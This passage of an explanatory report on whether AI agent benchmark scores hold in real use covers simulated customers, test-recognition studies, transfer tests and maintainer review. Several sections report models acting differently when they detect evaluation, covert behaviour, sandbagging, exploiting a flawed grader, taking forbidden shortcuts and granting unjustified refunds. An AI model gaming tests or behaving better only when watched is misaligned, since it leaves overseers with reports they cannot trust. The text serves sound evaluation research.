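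Across all ages in the US, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The difference in success remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. All speakers of African American Vernacular English in the study were Black and all speakers of Standard American English were White, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups.

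The differences in success between countries were not significant. Small differences in calibration error also mean little. With about 40 people per group, each level has about 27 conversations, so even a perfect simulator would show an error of around 5 points by chance.

Conversations with simulated users also fail for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 62% of the failures with people to the customer alone, compared with 40% of those with simulators. A developer who reads only simulated transcripts may therefore spend too much time on the agent's tool errors and too little on misunderstandings. However, the participants were acting out someone else's request. Real customers are less likely to misremember what they bought, so the success rates with participants may be somewhat lower than they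 would be with real customers.

### Customers who push for an exception

Real customers sometimes keep asking after the agent has refused, and have more reason to once they learn that it works. Kirgis and colleagues examined this in the 25 τ-bench airline tasks left after they excluded faulty ones. In 13 of these, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. A language-model judge searched the transcripts for cases where the agent gave in and granted an unjustified credit, refund or upgrade.

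The two models mentioned earlier were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo. Their pass^5 scores were similar, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. The scores can hide such a difference because an agent that gives in once in a task's five trials gets zero for that task, the same as an agent that gives in every time. Other kinds of failure also count the same as an unjustified refund.

The number of unjustified requests an agent grants depends on how many customers push for them. Suppose one customer in ten does, and one agent gives in to 5% of them while another gives in to 20%. In 100,000 conversations, the first agent would grant 500 unjustified requests and the second 2,000. The measured ratio comes from only 13 tasks and a judge's labels, so an airline should measure the rate again with its own policy and the kinds of pressure its customers use.

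### Making simulated customers more realistic

Running the test with several simulators shows how much the score depends on the choice of simulator. It doesn't reveal errors that the simulators share, and most simulators are too cooperative. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that the score would hold with real people. Caban similarly points out that graders may agree perfectly about unrealistic conversations.

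Varying the customer's manner within each task is more informative. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) generates many customers who share a goal but communicate differently. The evaluator must then weight them by how common they are. If an agent succeeds with 80% of patient customers and 50% of impatient ones, and 30% of the airline's customers are impatient, its expected success rate is 71%. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead searches for the most difficult behaviour consistent with the customer's goal. This helps find weaknesses, but the score doesn't predict average performance.

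Correcting one flaw in a simulator can make it less accurate in other respects. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to be less polite, calibration improved for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but worsened for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Giving the simulator an Indian name and city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and city increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyans. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that a prompt based on their own findings lowered the simulator's overall score for similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

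Evaluators can calibrate simulated users against real conversations. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using one set of conversations to improve the simulator and another, with different people and tasks, to check it. Automatic checks of single conversations can miss many faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) planted faults in simulated customers and compared the resulting conversations with normal ones. Depending on the fault, its combined score favoured the normal conversation in 48% to 71% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

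Evaluators can correct a simulated score with a small sample of conversations with people. Suppose an agent scores 75% with a simulator over 500 tasks. On a random 100 of them, it scores 74% with the simulator and 62% with people. Subtracting the 12-point gap from the 500-task score gives an estimate of 63%, with a standard error of 4 or 5 points. The sample should cover every kind of request and the main groups of customers, since an average gap can hide large errors for some of them. If the evaluator is comparing agents, people should talk to each one, because the gap may differ between agents.

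### What gives a test away

A model may notice that it is in a test even when the simulated customer is convincing. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports several clues that OpenAI has identified: inconsistent replies from tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Stronger models notice these more easily, so newer models may recognise a test that earlier ones did not.

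Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish clues in the environment from clues in the task. An evaluator can fix a clue in the environment, such as an obviously fake tool reply. But a request to help weaken a model's tendency to protect itself may look like a test in any environment, because deployed models rarely receive such requests. If they did receive one, they would be suspicious then too, so the test could still predict their behaviour.

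To separate the two, the researchers summarised tasks from records of their own institute's staff using Claude Code, a coding agent. They ran these tasks again in a simulated environment, where another model wrote the user's messages and the tool replies. Models shown a real and a simulated transcript side by side could barely tell them apart, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the simulated task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, every model tested found the transcripts more test-like than the real ones. Since the environment was fairly convincing, the task itself probably made these transcripts seem like tests. The real transcripts all came from one institute and one model, so the environment might be less convincing in other settings.

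### Measuring recognition

The simplest measure of test recognition is how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning or replies. Souly and colleagues found such remarks in 17.1% of cases for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with reasoning switched on. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so these figures are minimum rates of recognition. In this study, the model running the test could rewind a conversation when the tested model became suspicious, so counting only the final version would miss the earlier remarks.

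Asking the model directly usually reveals more. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models questions such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone, or whether the person asking already seemed to know what a good answer looked like. For each model, they chose up to five questions that best separated the two groups on a small calibration sample. The AUROC for telling the groups apart (0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each closed-model developer's models, the newest scored highest.

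These figures describe what models can detect when asked, which may be more than they notice while working. They also depend on the transcripts. Agents produced 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the test ones, so models could improve their scores just by recognising short exam-style questions. Every judge rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, whether the transcripts came from tests or real use. Li and colleagues attribute 11% of the variation in ratings of real transcripts to the model that wrote them.

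Developers can also check a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

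### Noticing a test and acting on it

A model can mention a test and behave as usual, or behave differently without mentioning the test. Measuring how recognising a test affects behaviour therefore requires changing what the model believes or comparing tests with real use. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported an experiment of the first type. According to the summary in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased covert behaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. The models would therefore have looked safer in the test than they were.

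OpenAI's newer results suggest the opposite. In November 2026, its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points, Infobae reports. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings. Where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the text, they succeeded in 22.8%, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers did not assign these guesses at random, and they matched tests to real sessions only approximately, so other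 differences may explain part of both gaps.

An informal experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) tempted agents to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without one added line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the added line told the models about the test, so they didn't have to notice it themselves. Fable 5.2 still exploited a flawed grader in a more ordinary coding task, so good behaviour in an obvious trap may not carry over to real work.

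The effect appears to differ between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research on open-weight models in which adding or removing remarks about a test had little or no effect on their answers. Recognising a test can also affect capability scores, because a model may deliberately underperform, or it may identify the benchmark and look for the answers, as in the BrowseComp investigation.

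Suppose an agent respects warnings in 70% of trials when it suspects nothing and in 90% when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test in 60% of trials, its score is

$$0.40 \times 70 + 0.60 \times 90 = 82\%$$

but in real use, where it suspects nothing, it would manage only 70%. Discarding the trials in which the agent mentions a test doesn't solve the problem. If it mentions half of the tests it recognises, the remaining trials still give a score of 79%.

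### Making tests harder to recognise

Tasks built from real use remove many of the clues that a model is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method that takes the opening of a real conversation, with personal details removed, and has the new model continue it. Models then suspect a test about as rarely as they do in real use. But OpenAI warns that even these simulations can look artificial if later tool replies contradict earlier ones. The method also needs access to private conversations, and old conversations contain few examples of tasks that people have not yet given to agents.

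Realism ratings can catch mistakes before the tested model sees them. A filter in Petri, a tool for simulating test environments, scores each message or tool reply and sends it back for revision if the score is too low. The rating depends on the model that gives it, and a stronger model may notice clues that the rater missed. Evaluators should therefore check again whether each new model recognises the test. They should also avoid repeatedly revising a test until the model stops mentioning that it is being tested, since the model may still recognise the test without saying so.

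An evaluator can estimate how much recognising a test changes the agent's score by giving the agent matched versions of the same tasks, one realistic and one obviously artificial. As with rewritten tasks, 50 pairs with five trials per version are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. The versions must be equally difficult, which is hard to arrange because realistic data is often messier. The evaluator should also measure how often the agent recognises each version as a test. If it recognises both equally often, similar scores don't show that it would behave the same way in real use.

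## Designing a test of transfer

Each check so far measures one way in which a score can mislead. To find out whether a score holds in the target setting when all of these faults act together, the evaluator can predict the agent's success there and test the prediction on new tasks. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the predicted success rate and the largest error that the decision can tolerate.
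2. List the differences between the benchmark and the target setting that could change the decision.
3. Write new tasks and vary those differences across them.
4. Keep some families of tasks away from everyone who builds or tunes the agent.
5. Average each task's trials first, then calculate the uncertainty from the spread between tasks.
6. Apply a decision rule written before the first trial.

A hypothetical electricity supplier is considering an agent for three kinds of request: recording a meter reading (easy), correcting a bill (medium) and settling a disputed debt (hard). The agent scored 74% on a public benchmark with simulated customers.

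### Conditions held fixed and conditions sampled

Generalizability theory comes from the study of educational and psychological tests. It treats a score as one draw from all the scores that the evaluator would have accepted just as readily, with other tasks, other judges or other days. Each type of condition that could have been different is a facet. Stanford AIMS Lab applies the theory to models ($p$) that answer items ($i$) scored by raters ($r$). It works with the log-odds of success, $\eta$, which is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the effects are independent, their variances add:

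$$\text{variance of } \eta = (v_p + v_i + v_r) + (v_{pi} + v_{pr} + v_{ir} + v_{pir})$$

The first three terms measure differences between models, between items and between raters, and the others measure interactions. For example, $v_{pi}$ is large if particular models do unusually well on particular items, as they would if they had memorized those items. A transfer test adds facets for configurations and users.

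The generalizability coefficient is the share of this variance that comes from real differences between models. A benchmark with a high coefficient separates models well on average, but it may still fail to separate the best ones if they pass nearly every item. The supplier has only one agent, so it needs to estimate the error in that agent's success rate instead.

For each facet, the evaluator has to decide whether its conditions are fixed or sampled. A fixed facet contains only the conditions in the test. It adds no sampling error, but the claim doesn't extend beyond those conditions. A sampled facet stands for a wider set, and its error shrinks only when the evaluator draws more conditions from that set. The supplier might decide as follows:

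| Facet | Treatment | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fixed | The claim lapses when the model changes |
| Requests | Sampled | More tasks reduce the error |
| Customers | Sampled | More people reduce the error |
| Configuration | Fixed if the supplier will use only those tested, otherwise sampled | More configurations reduce the error if sampled |
| Grading rules | Fixed | A wrong rule biases every result |

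To see whether a change of configuration affects some tasks more than others, the evaluator needs at least two trials of each task in each configuration. With only one trial, the evaluator cannot distinguish differences in the effect across tasks from run-to-run noise.

### Reweighting to another mix of tasks

The benchmark contains many more easy tasks than the supplier's real workload:

| Request | Success | Benchmark share | Supplier's share |
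|---|---|---|---|
| Meter reading (easy) | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Bill correction (medium) | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Disputed debt (hard) | 20% | 10% | 40% |

The two averages are

$$0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.30 \times 0.60 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.74$$

$$0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.20 = 0.50$$

The agent's runs are the same in both cases, so the whole 24-point drop comes from the mix of requests.

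Carrying the results over in this way assumes that, within each class, the agent succeeds as often on the supplier's requests as on the benchmark's tasks, which may be false. Suppose the supplier's customers often don't have the bill in front of them, so the agent succeeds on 45% of bill corrections rather than 60%, and on 10% of disputed debts rather than 20%. Its overall success rate is then 40%, and the reweighted estimate is 10 points too high. The supplier has to measure success within each class on requests like its own.

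The benchmark also has to include every kind of real request. If a tenth of the supplier's requests concern solar panels and the benchmark has none, overall success could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, even if the estimate of 50% for the other requests is right.

The classes must depend on the request, not on the agent's result. If "hard" means "the agent failed it", nobody can count the hard requests in the supplier's records.

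Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise when the benchmark has few tasks of a kind that is common in deployment. If 50 tasks follow the benchmark's shares, only five are disputed debts, but they carry 40% of the weight. With one run per task, the standard error is 5.3 points for the raw score and 8.8 for the reweighted score. It would be 6.0 points if the 50 tasks followed the supplier's shares instead.

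### One configuration or four

Suppose the agent's average success varies between configurations with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the supplier wants a claim about all the configurations it might use. If it tests $m$ of them, drawn independently, the error from the choice of configurations is

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{m}}$$

One configuration leaves an error of 6 points, however many trials the supplier runs in it. Four configurations leave 3 points.

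Testing four configurations need not take more runs than testing one. With 50 tasks and the between-task and within-task variances from the earlier worked example, running each task four times in one configuration takes 200 runs and gives a total standard error of 8.1 points. Running each task once in each of four configurations also takes 200 runs, and it gives a total standard error of 6.3 points if a change of configuration affects all tasks equally.

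The configurations have to be independent draws. Four versions of a prompt written by one engineer probably share strengths and weaknesses. If their effects have a correlation of 0.5, the error from four configurations is 4.7 points, compared with 3 if they were independent.

Four configurations also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the supplier observes a standard deviation of 6 points among them, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 3 to 22 points, assuming a normal distribution. Earlier studies of similar agents can help improve the estimate. A supplier that will only ever use one configuration can avoid the problem by testing that configuration and limiting its claim to it.

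### A language effect that changed direction

Chen tested whether an effect found in τ-bench's retail tasks would carry over to its airline tasks. The simulated customer wrote in either English or Chinese, while the agent's policy, tool descriptions and error messages stayed in English. Chen measured the share of runs that stalled, defined as at least five agent replies in a row with no tool call and no more than two tokens each. A language model from another developer, which was not told the hypothesis, judged 210 runs, and its judgments matched the results of this definition on 98.1% of them.

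Only one of the four agents ever stalled, so the comparison rests on that agent:

| Domain | Runs per language | Stalled, English customer | Stalled, Chinese customer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (30 tasks) | 540 | 6.48% | 13.15% | +6.67 |
| Airline (50 tasks) | 600 | 9.67% | 4.33% | −5.33 |

The airline difference has a 95% interval from −8.15 to −2.51. Chen also directly compared the two differences, because separate intervals don't generally show whether two effects differ. The gap between them was 12.00 points, with an interval from 7.67 to 16.33. Both intervals use tasks, rather than runs, as the sampled units.

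This result rules out any general claim that a Chinese-speaking customer makes the agent stall more, or that one makes it stall less. An evaluator who had measured only the retail tasks and added 6.67 points to the airline's stall rate would have made the estimate worse. The reversal matched the second of two interpretations Chen had written down in advance, so Chen limited the original finding to the retail configuration.

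The experiment can't explain the reversal. The two domains differ in their tasks, tools and usual rate of stalling, and any of these could be responsible. It also doesn't show how other agents would behave. Chen had planned to include an agent from another developer, but dropped it under a rule set beforehand because it never stalled in 120 pilot runs. The customers were also language models, and one provider served every model.

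In generalizability theory terms, domain is a sampled facet here, and Chen sampled two domains. The average effect is +0.7 points with a standard error of 6 points, so it is almost useless for predicting the effect in a third domain.

Chen found no clear effect of the customer's language on success in either domain, so success rates alone would not have shown the reversal. In the airline domain, the difference was −2.0 points, with an interval from −7.1 to 3.1.

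A second experiment shows why evaluators should also test differences in combination. In the retail domain, Chen compared the effects of translating the agent's own documents into Chinese one at a time and all together:

| Documents in Chinese | Stalled runs | Change in success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | |
| Tool descriptions | 0.6% | +9.6 |
| Policy | 2.6% | +5.1 |
| Error messages | 4.5% | +5.2 |
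| All three | 1.8% | +5.6 |

The changes in success from translating each document separately add up to almost 20 points, but translating everything raised success by only 5.6 points. A partly translated agent's success rate therefore may not fall between those of an English agent and a Chinese one. The ranking of the three documents by effect is less certain, because Chen ran the English baseline and the full translation at least a day before the single-document versions, and the provider may have changed the models in between.

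### New tasks and unseen families

The supplier can test combinations of differences without running every combination on every task. Suppose it has listed four differences: vague first messages, a second language, renamed database fields and occasional tool failures. Each can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. If the harness assigns a random combination to each trial, each difference is present in about half of the trials, and every task helps to estimate the effect of each difference. As with rewritten tasks, running the same task with and without a difference helps.

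The tasks should be new, because developers adjust prompts and tools until the agent handles the requests they have seen. Rewording an old request tests whether the agent copes with new wording, but not whether it can handle a kind of request its developers didn't anticipate.

To test transfer, the supplier can choose some families of requests at random, such as moving house or exporting solar power, and hide them from the developers until the test. A lower success rate on these families than on equally difficult familiar ones suggests that part of the score came from tuning. The number of families matters as well as the number of tasks, because sixty tasks from two unseen families still cover only two of the kinds of request that customers might bring.

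### How 15 models coped with changed conditions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* offers a protocol for testing several of these differences. The study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after removing faulty ones. It ran each task five times unchanged, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. It then tried five rewordings of each task, injected tool and login failures with probability 0.2, and changed the names and data formats in the tools.

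Their measure of consistency across the unchanged runs is equivalent to

$$\text{average over tasks of } \left[1 - 4\,\hat{p}_t(1-\hat{p}_t)\right]$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ is the observed success rate on task $t$. A task that always passes or always fails contributes 1, and a task that passes half the time contributes 0. The measure is therefore the within-task variance on another scale. Five trials make it look too high. A task that is really a coin flip contributes 0.2 on average instead of 0. An agent that fails every task scores a perfect 1, so the figure only makes sense next to the success rate.

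Consistency was low or modest for all 15 models, and the newest ones didn't reliably do better on both benchmarks. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the rate under normal conditions, capped at 1. Most models stayed close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning had a more uneven effect, and many models lost accuracy. A supplier that can vary only one thing might therefore vary how customers phrase their requests. However, the tool failures and format changes tested cover only some of the changes that agents meet in practice.

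The ratio doesn't show the starting score or the changes on individual tasks. Falls from 80% to 72% and from 20% to 18% both give 0.9. If a rewording helps on ten tasks and hurts on ten others, the ratio stays at 1, although 20 customers would get a different result. Because the ratio is capped at 1, chance can lower it but never raise it above 1. It is better to report the ratio with the changes on individual tasks.

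One study combined consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence into a single reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while success rates rose much more. The study used only one scaffold for each benchmark. Changing the scaffold can shift a score by 20 points, so a different scaffold might well change which models appear robust.

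They also recommend benchmarks with adjustable settings, so an evaluator can rename fields, reorder replies or set the rate of failures to match the target environment. Repeating the test at intervals would show whether an agent still works after its databases and tools change.

### Can validity be multiplied?

After checking the tasks, the simulated users and the grading separately, an evaluator might want one figure for all three. Caban proposes

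$$V_{\text{total}} \leq V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

where $V_1$ is how closely the tasks match the intended ones, $V_2$ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and $V_3$ is how well the grading agrees with an independent human reference. Values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75 give a limit of 0.42. At 0.50 or below, Caban advises against using the score for important decisions without independent validation, and at 0.30 or below the evaluator should redesign the test. Caban presents the formula as a conceptual model rather than a proved result, and it assumes that the three stages fail independently.

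The formula doesn't hold when faults have a common cause. Suppose the three values are the shares of trials that are sound at each stage. If the faults are independent, the share of trials that are sound at all three stages is the product, 42%. But an ambiguous refund policy could spoil the task, the customer's instructions and the grading in the same trials. If the faults overlap as much as possible, the share is 70%, so the product is not an upper limit. If the faults never coincide, the share is only 25%.

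Caban argues that using one developer's models at every stage makes the true validity lower than the product suggests, because estimates taken from other tests miss the biases those models share. This can happen. For example, a simulated customer and a judge from the same developer might both favour long, polite replies, which would make the score too high. But this shows only that the estimates can be too high. The product still isn't an upper limit on validity, because faults that occur in the same trials leave more of the other trials sound.

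Errors at different stages can also cancel. If a cooperative simulator adds 8 points to the score and a strict grader takes 8 away, the score is correct even though both stages are faulty. If the grader is lenient and also adds 8 points, the score is 16 points too high. The formula treats these cases alike because its factors don't show whether an error raises or lowers the score, so the supplier has to know the direction of each error to correct a score. Both faults need fixing even when they cancel, because they may not cancel for the next agent.

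The first factor, $V_1$, has a similar problem. Caban defines it as one minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. The distance between the supplier's requests and the benchmark's tasks is 0.40, so $V_1$ is 0.60. But if the agent's success rate within each class is the same on the requests as on the tasks, reweighting removes the error. If the agent also does equally well on all three classes, no reweighting is necessary.

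The third factor doesn't exist for most of the benchmarks that Caban examines. A grading program has no second rater to compare it with, so Caban leaves $V_3$ and the total blank for all five configurations in the survey. The reported figures need care too. Caban sets $V_1$ for τ-bench's retail tasks at 0.62, using the do-nothing agent's 38% from the airline tasks. Using its 6% from the retail tasks would give about 0.94.

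Caban is right that several moderate faults can together do serious damage. To correct a score, though, it is more useful to estimate how many points each fault adds or subtracts, with an uncertainty for each estimate, and then test the corrected score as a whole.

### A rule fixed before the first trial

A common way to test a prediction is to check whether the new result differs significantly from it. A prediction passes this check more easily when the test has few tasks, because a small test will rarely find a significant difference. The supplier should instead require evidence that the difference is small.

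Suppose the supplier can tolerate an error of 10 percentage points. Its rule could be that the prediction holds if the 90% interval for the observed rate minus the predicted rate lies entirely between −10 and +10, and fails if the interval lies entirely outside that range. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the rule should state whether the supplier will then pay for more tasks or reject the agent.

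A smaller tolerance requires a larger test. With the variances of the earlier example, four trials per task and a tolerance of 10 points, 130 tasks give about an 80% chance of confirming a prediction that is exactly right. A tolerance of 5 points would require about 520 tasks for the same chance. With only 50 tasks, the interval extends 9 points in each direction, so the test could confirm a prediction to within 10 points only if the result fell within 1 point of it. These numbers assume independent tasks, and tasks from the same family would require a larger test.

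The analysis has to group trials by task here too. Treating the 520 trials of the 130-task test as independent would give a standard error of about 2 points instead of 3.4.

The supplier can use a second rule to decide when the agent may act alone. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance on automated benchmarks, notes that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person reviews its work but not when it acts alone. The supplier could let the agent act alone on a kind of request only if the lower end of the 95% interval for its success rate on that kind is above 80%, and have staff approve everything else.

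Plans sometimes have to change during a test. Chen planned to have 200 stalled runs independently judged, but only 106 existed, so Chen sent all of them to the judge and recorded the change. A dated list of such changes shows readers which decisions the evaluator made after looking at the data.

Others can check the result only if the records are kept. In a comment to NIST, Princeton University asks the agency to treat the release of transcripts as a condition for credible safety evaluation. In their τ-bench study, Princeton's researchers found from the transcripts that wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules, which success rates don't show. Princeton also asks evaluators to report how much each task's results vary between runs and how scores change under different conditions. Chen's published records keep the original and corrected verdicts side by side, so readers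 can trace every correction. A supplier can't publish conversations that contain customers' details, but it can give an outside auditor access to them.

### A one-page report

The supplier will use the agent in exactly four configurations, one for each of its regional offices. It estimates each correction for its own mix of requests, and removes the earlier faults before measuring the next one so that it doesn't count any fault twice.

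| Step | Change in points | Estimate | Standard error added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, 200 public tasks with five trials each | | 74% | |
| The supplier's mix of requests | −24 | 50% | 3.4 (tasks and run-to-run noise) |
| Memorized answers, from rewritten tasks | −3 | 47% | 2.0 |
| Wrong verdicts, from reviewed trials | +2 | 49% | 2.0 |
| People in place of simulated customers | −5 | 44% | 4.0 |
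| The four office configurations | −2 | 42% | 2.0 |

The prediction is 42%. If the errors are independent, their combined standard error is 6.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of 30% to 54%. The supplier commits to the 42% prediction and tests it on new tasks.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rules set beforehand | The prediction holds if the 90% interval for the difference lies within 10 points of zero. The agent acts alone on a kind of request if the lower end of its 95% interval is above 80% |
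| Test | 130 new tasks in the supplier's mix, once in each configuration, with recruited people as customers |
| Result | 45%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 52% |
| Difference from the prediction | +3 points, with a 90% interval from −2.6 to 8.6, so the prediction holds |
| By kind of request | Meter readings 93% (interval 85% to 100%), bill corrections 50%, disputed debts 16% |
| Unseen families, half of the tasks | 42%, against 48% on familiar families. The gap of 6 points has a 95% interval from −7 to 19, so a substantial drop remains possible |
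| Other configurations | Typically 6 points higher or lower, so an update calls for a new test |
| Rare errors | A mistake in one conversation in 500 had a 35% chance of never appearing |
| Customers | Recruited people may behave differently from people with a real bill to pay |
| Records | Dated prediction, task list, settings, transcripts, original and corrected verdicts, list of changes to the plan |

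The supplier can then claim: "With this model version and these four configurations, the agent completes about 45% of new requests in our current mix when recruited people play the customers (95% interval 38% to 52%). It completes 93% of meter readings (85% to 100%), which meets our rule for letting it record them without staff approval."

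## Checking scores against real use

The supplier confirmed its prediction with recruited people, who had no real bill to pay. To find out whether the score holds for actual customers, it has to compare the score with results from real work. It can choose from five methods, listed here from the furthest from real use to the closest:

| Method | Main cost | What it can show | Main bias | When to stop |
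|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts review trials that passed | Expert time | Whether the people who need the work would accept it | Experts disagree, and the agent can't respond to their comments | After about 100 passes, when the 95% interval is roughly 10 points either way |
| Replay of past tasks | Rebuilding old files, tools and data | How the agent handles requests that people really made | The records leave out requests that never reached the old system | At a planned sample size, or at once if replaying the old agent doesn't reproduce its known results |
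| Shadow run: agent and staff handle the same live requests, and only the staff's work counts | Computing, and review of two answers per request | Success on current requests | Nobody reacts to the agent's answers | At a planned number of requests |
| Limited release with random assignment | Harm from real mistakes | The effect on customers, staff time and costs | People refuse, drop out or withhold tasks | At a planned sample size, or earlier if errors pass a set limit |
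| Monitoring after release | Permanent audits | Rare failures and changes over time | No comparison group, and many errors go unreported | Never, but the supplier pauses the agent if errors pass a set limit |

### Three gaps between a score and real results

Results in use can fall short of a score because the agent does worse on real tasks, because people apply a higher standard of success than the grader, or because the organization can't use what the agent produces. Suppose a coding agent passes 70% of a benchmark's tasks and a software company then tries it on its own bugs:

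| Measure | Result | Reason for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks where the patch passes the tests | 70% | |
| Company bugs where the patch passes similar tests | 58% | Real tasks are harder for the agent |
| Company bugs where reviewers would accept the patch | 41% | Reviewers have a higher standard |
| Company bugs with a fix released within a month | 25% | The company has too few reviewers |

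Of the 45-point drop between the first and last rows, 29 points come from the benchmark overstating the agent's success. The other 16 come from the company, and hiring a reviewer might recover more of them than buying a better agent. Someone who saw only those two rows could easily blame the agent for the whole drop.

### Would maintainers accept the patches?

Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes a project merges into its code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Most of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all from scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes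 and gave their main reason.

Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate counts as half the human level.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the benchmark score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23% of all the agents' patches, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

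The standard error of 2.7 leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline of 68% comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which alone could put the adjusted gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. The gap also differed between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so a company should have its own reviewers repeat the exercise.

The maintainers rejected patches that didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or were poorly written (for example, too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions). A patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug is a false pass, but maintainers who reject a patch for its style are applying a higher standard than the tests. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. Both measures used the same tasks, so the study doesn't show whether agents do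 worse on other tasks.

METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce acceptable patches. Each had one attempt, while human developers normally revise their patches after review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style complaints. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. Its check found an exception in only one of 27 issues, although OpenAI's audit found that some of the benchmark's tests were too strict.

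The higher standard has a much larger effect on METR's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

### Replaying past work

Replay tests a new agent on requests from the records of earlier work. In *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) built 75 tasks from researchers' own sessions with agents. They cut each session off at a real request and restored the files as they were at that moment, including failed attempts and outdated drafts. They also gave the agent a summary of earlier decisions that still applied.

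Three of the seven models tested passed about 69% of tasks when the checklist covered only the requested deliverables and general good practice. When it also covered the earlier decisions and the existing files, the pass rates for the same work fell to between 28% and 40%, a drop due entirely to the higher standard. A task passes only if every item does, so a longer checklist can't raise the pass rate. But the extra items also separated the models, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's lead over Kimi-K3 grew from 0.4 to 11.6 points.

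In one task, two runs each got a broken training script working again, but one of them also changed parts of the method that a reference paper in the project required. Both would have passed a check that only tested whether the script ran.

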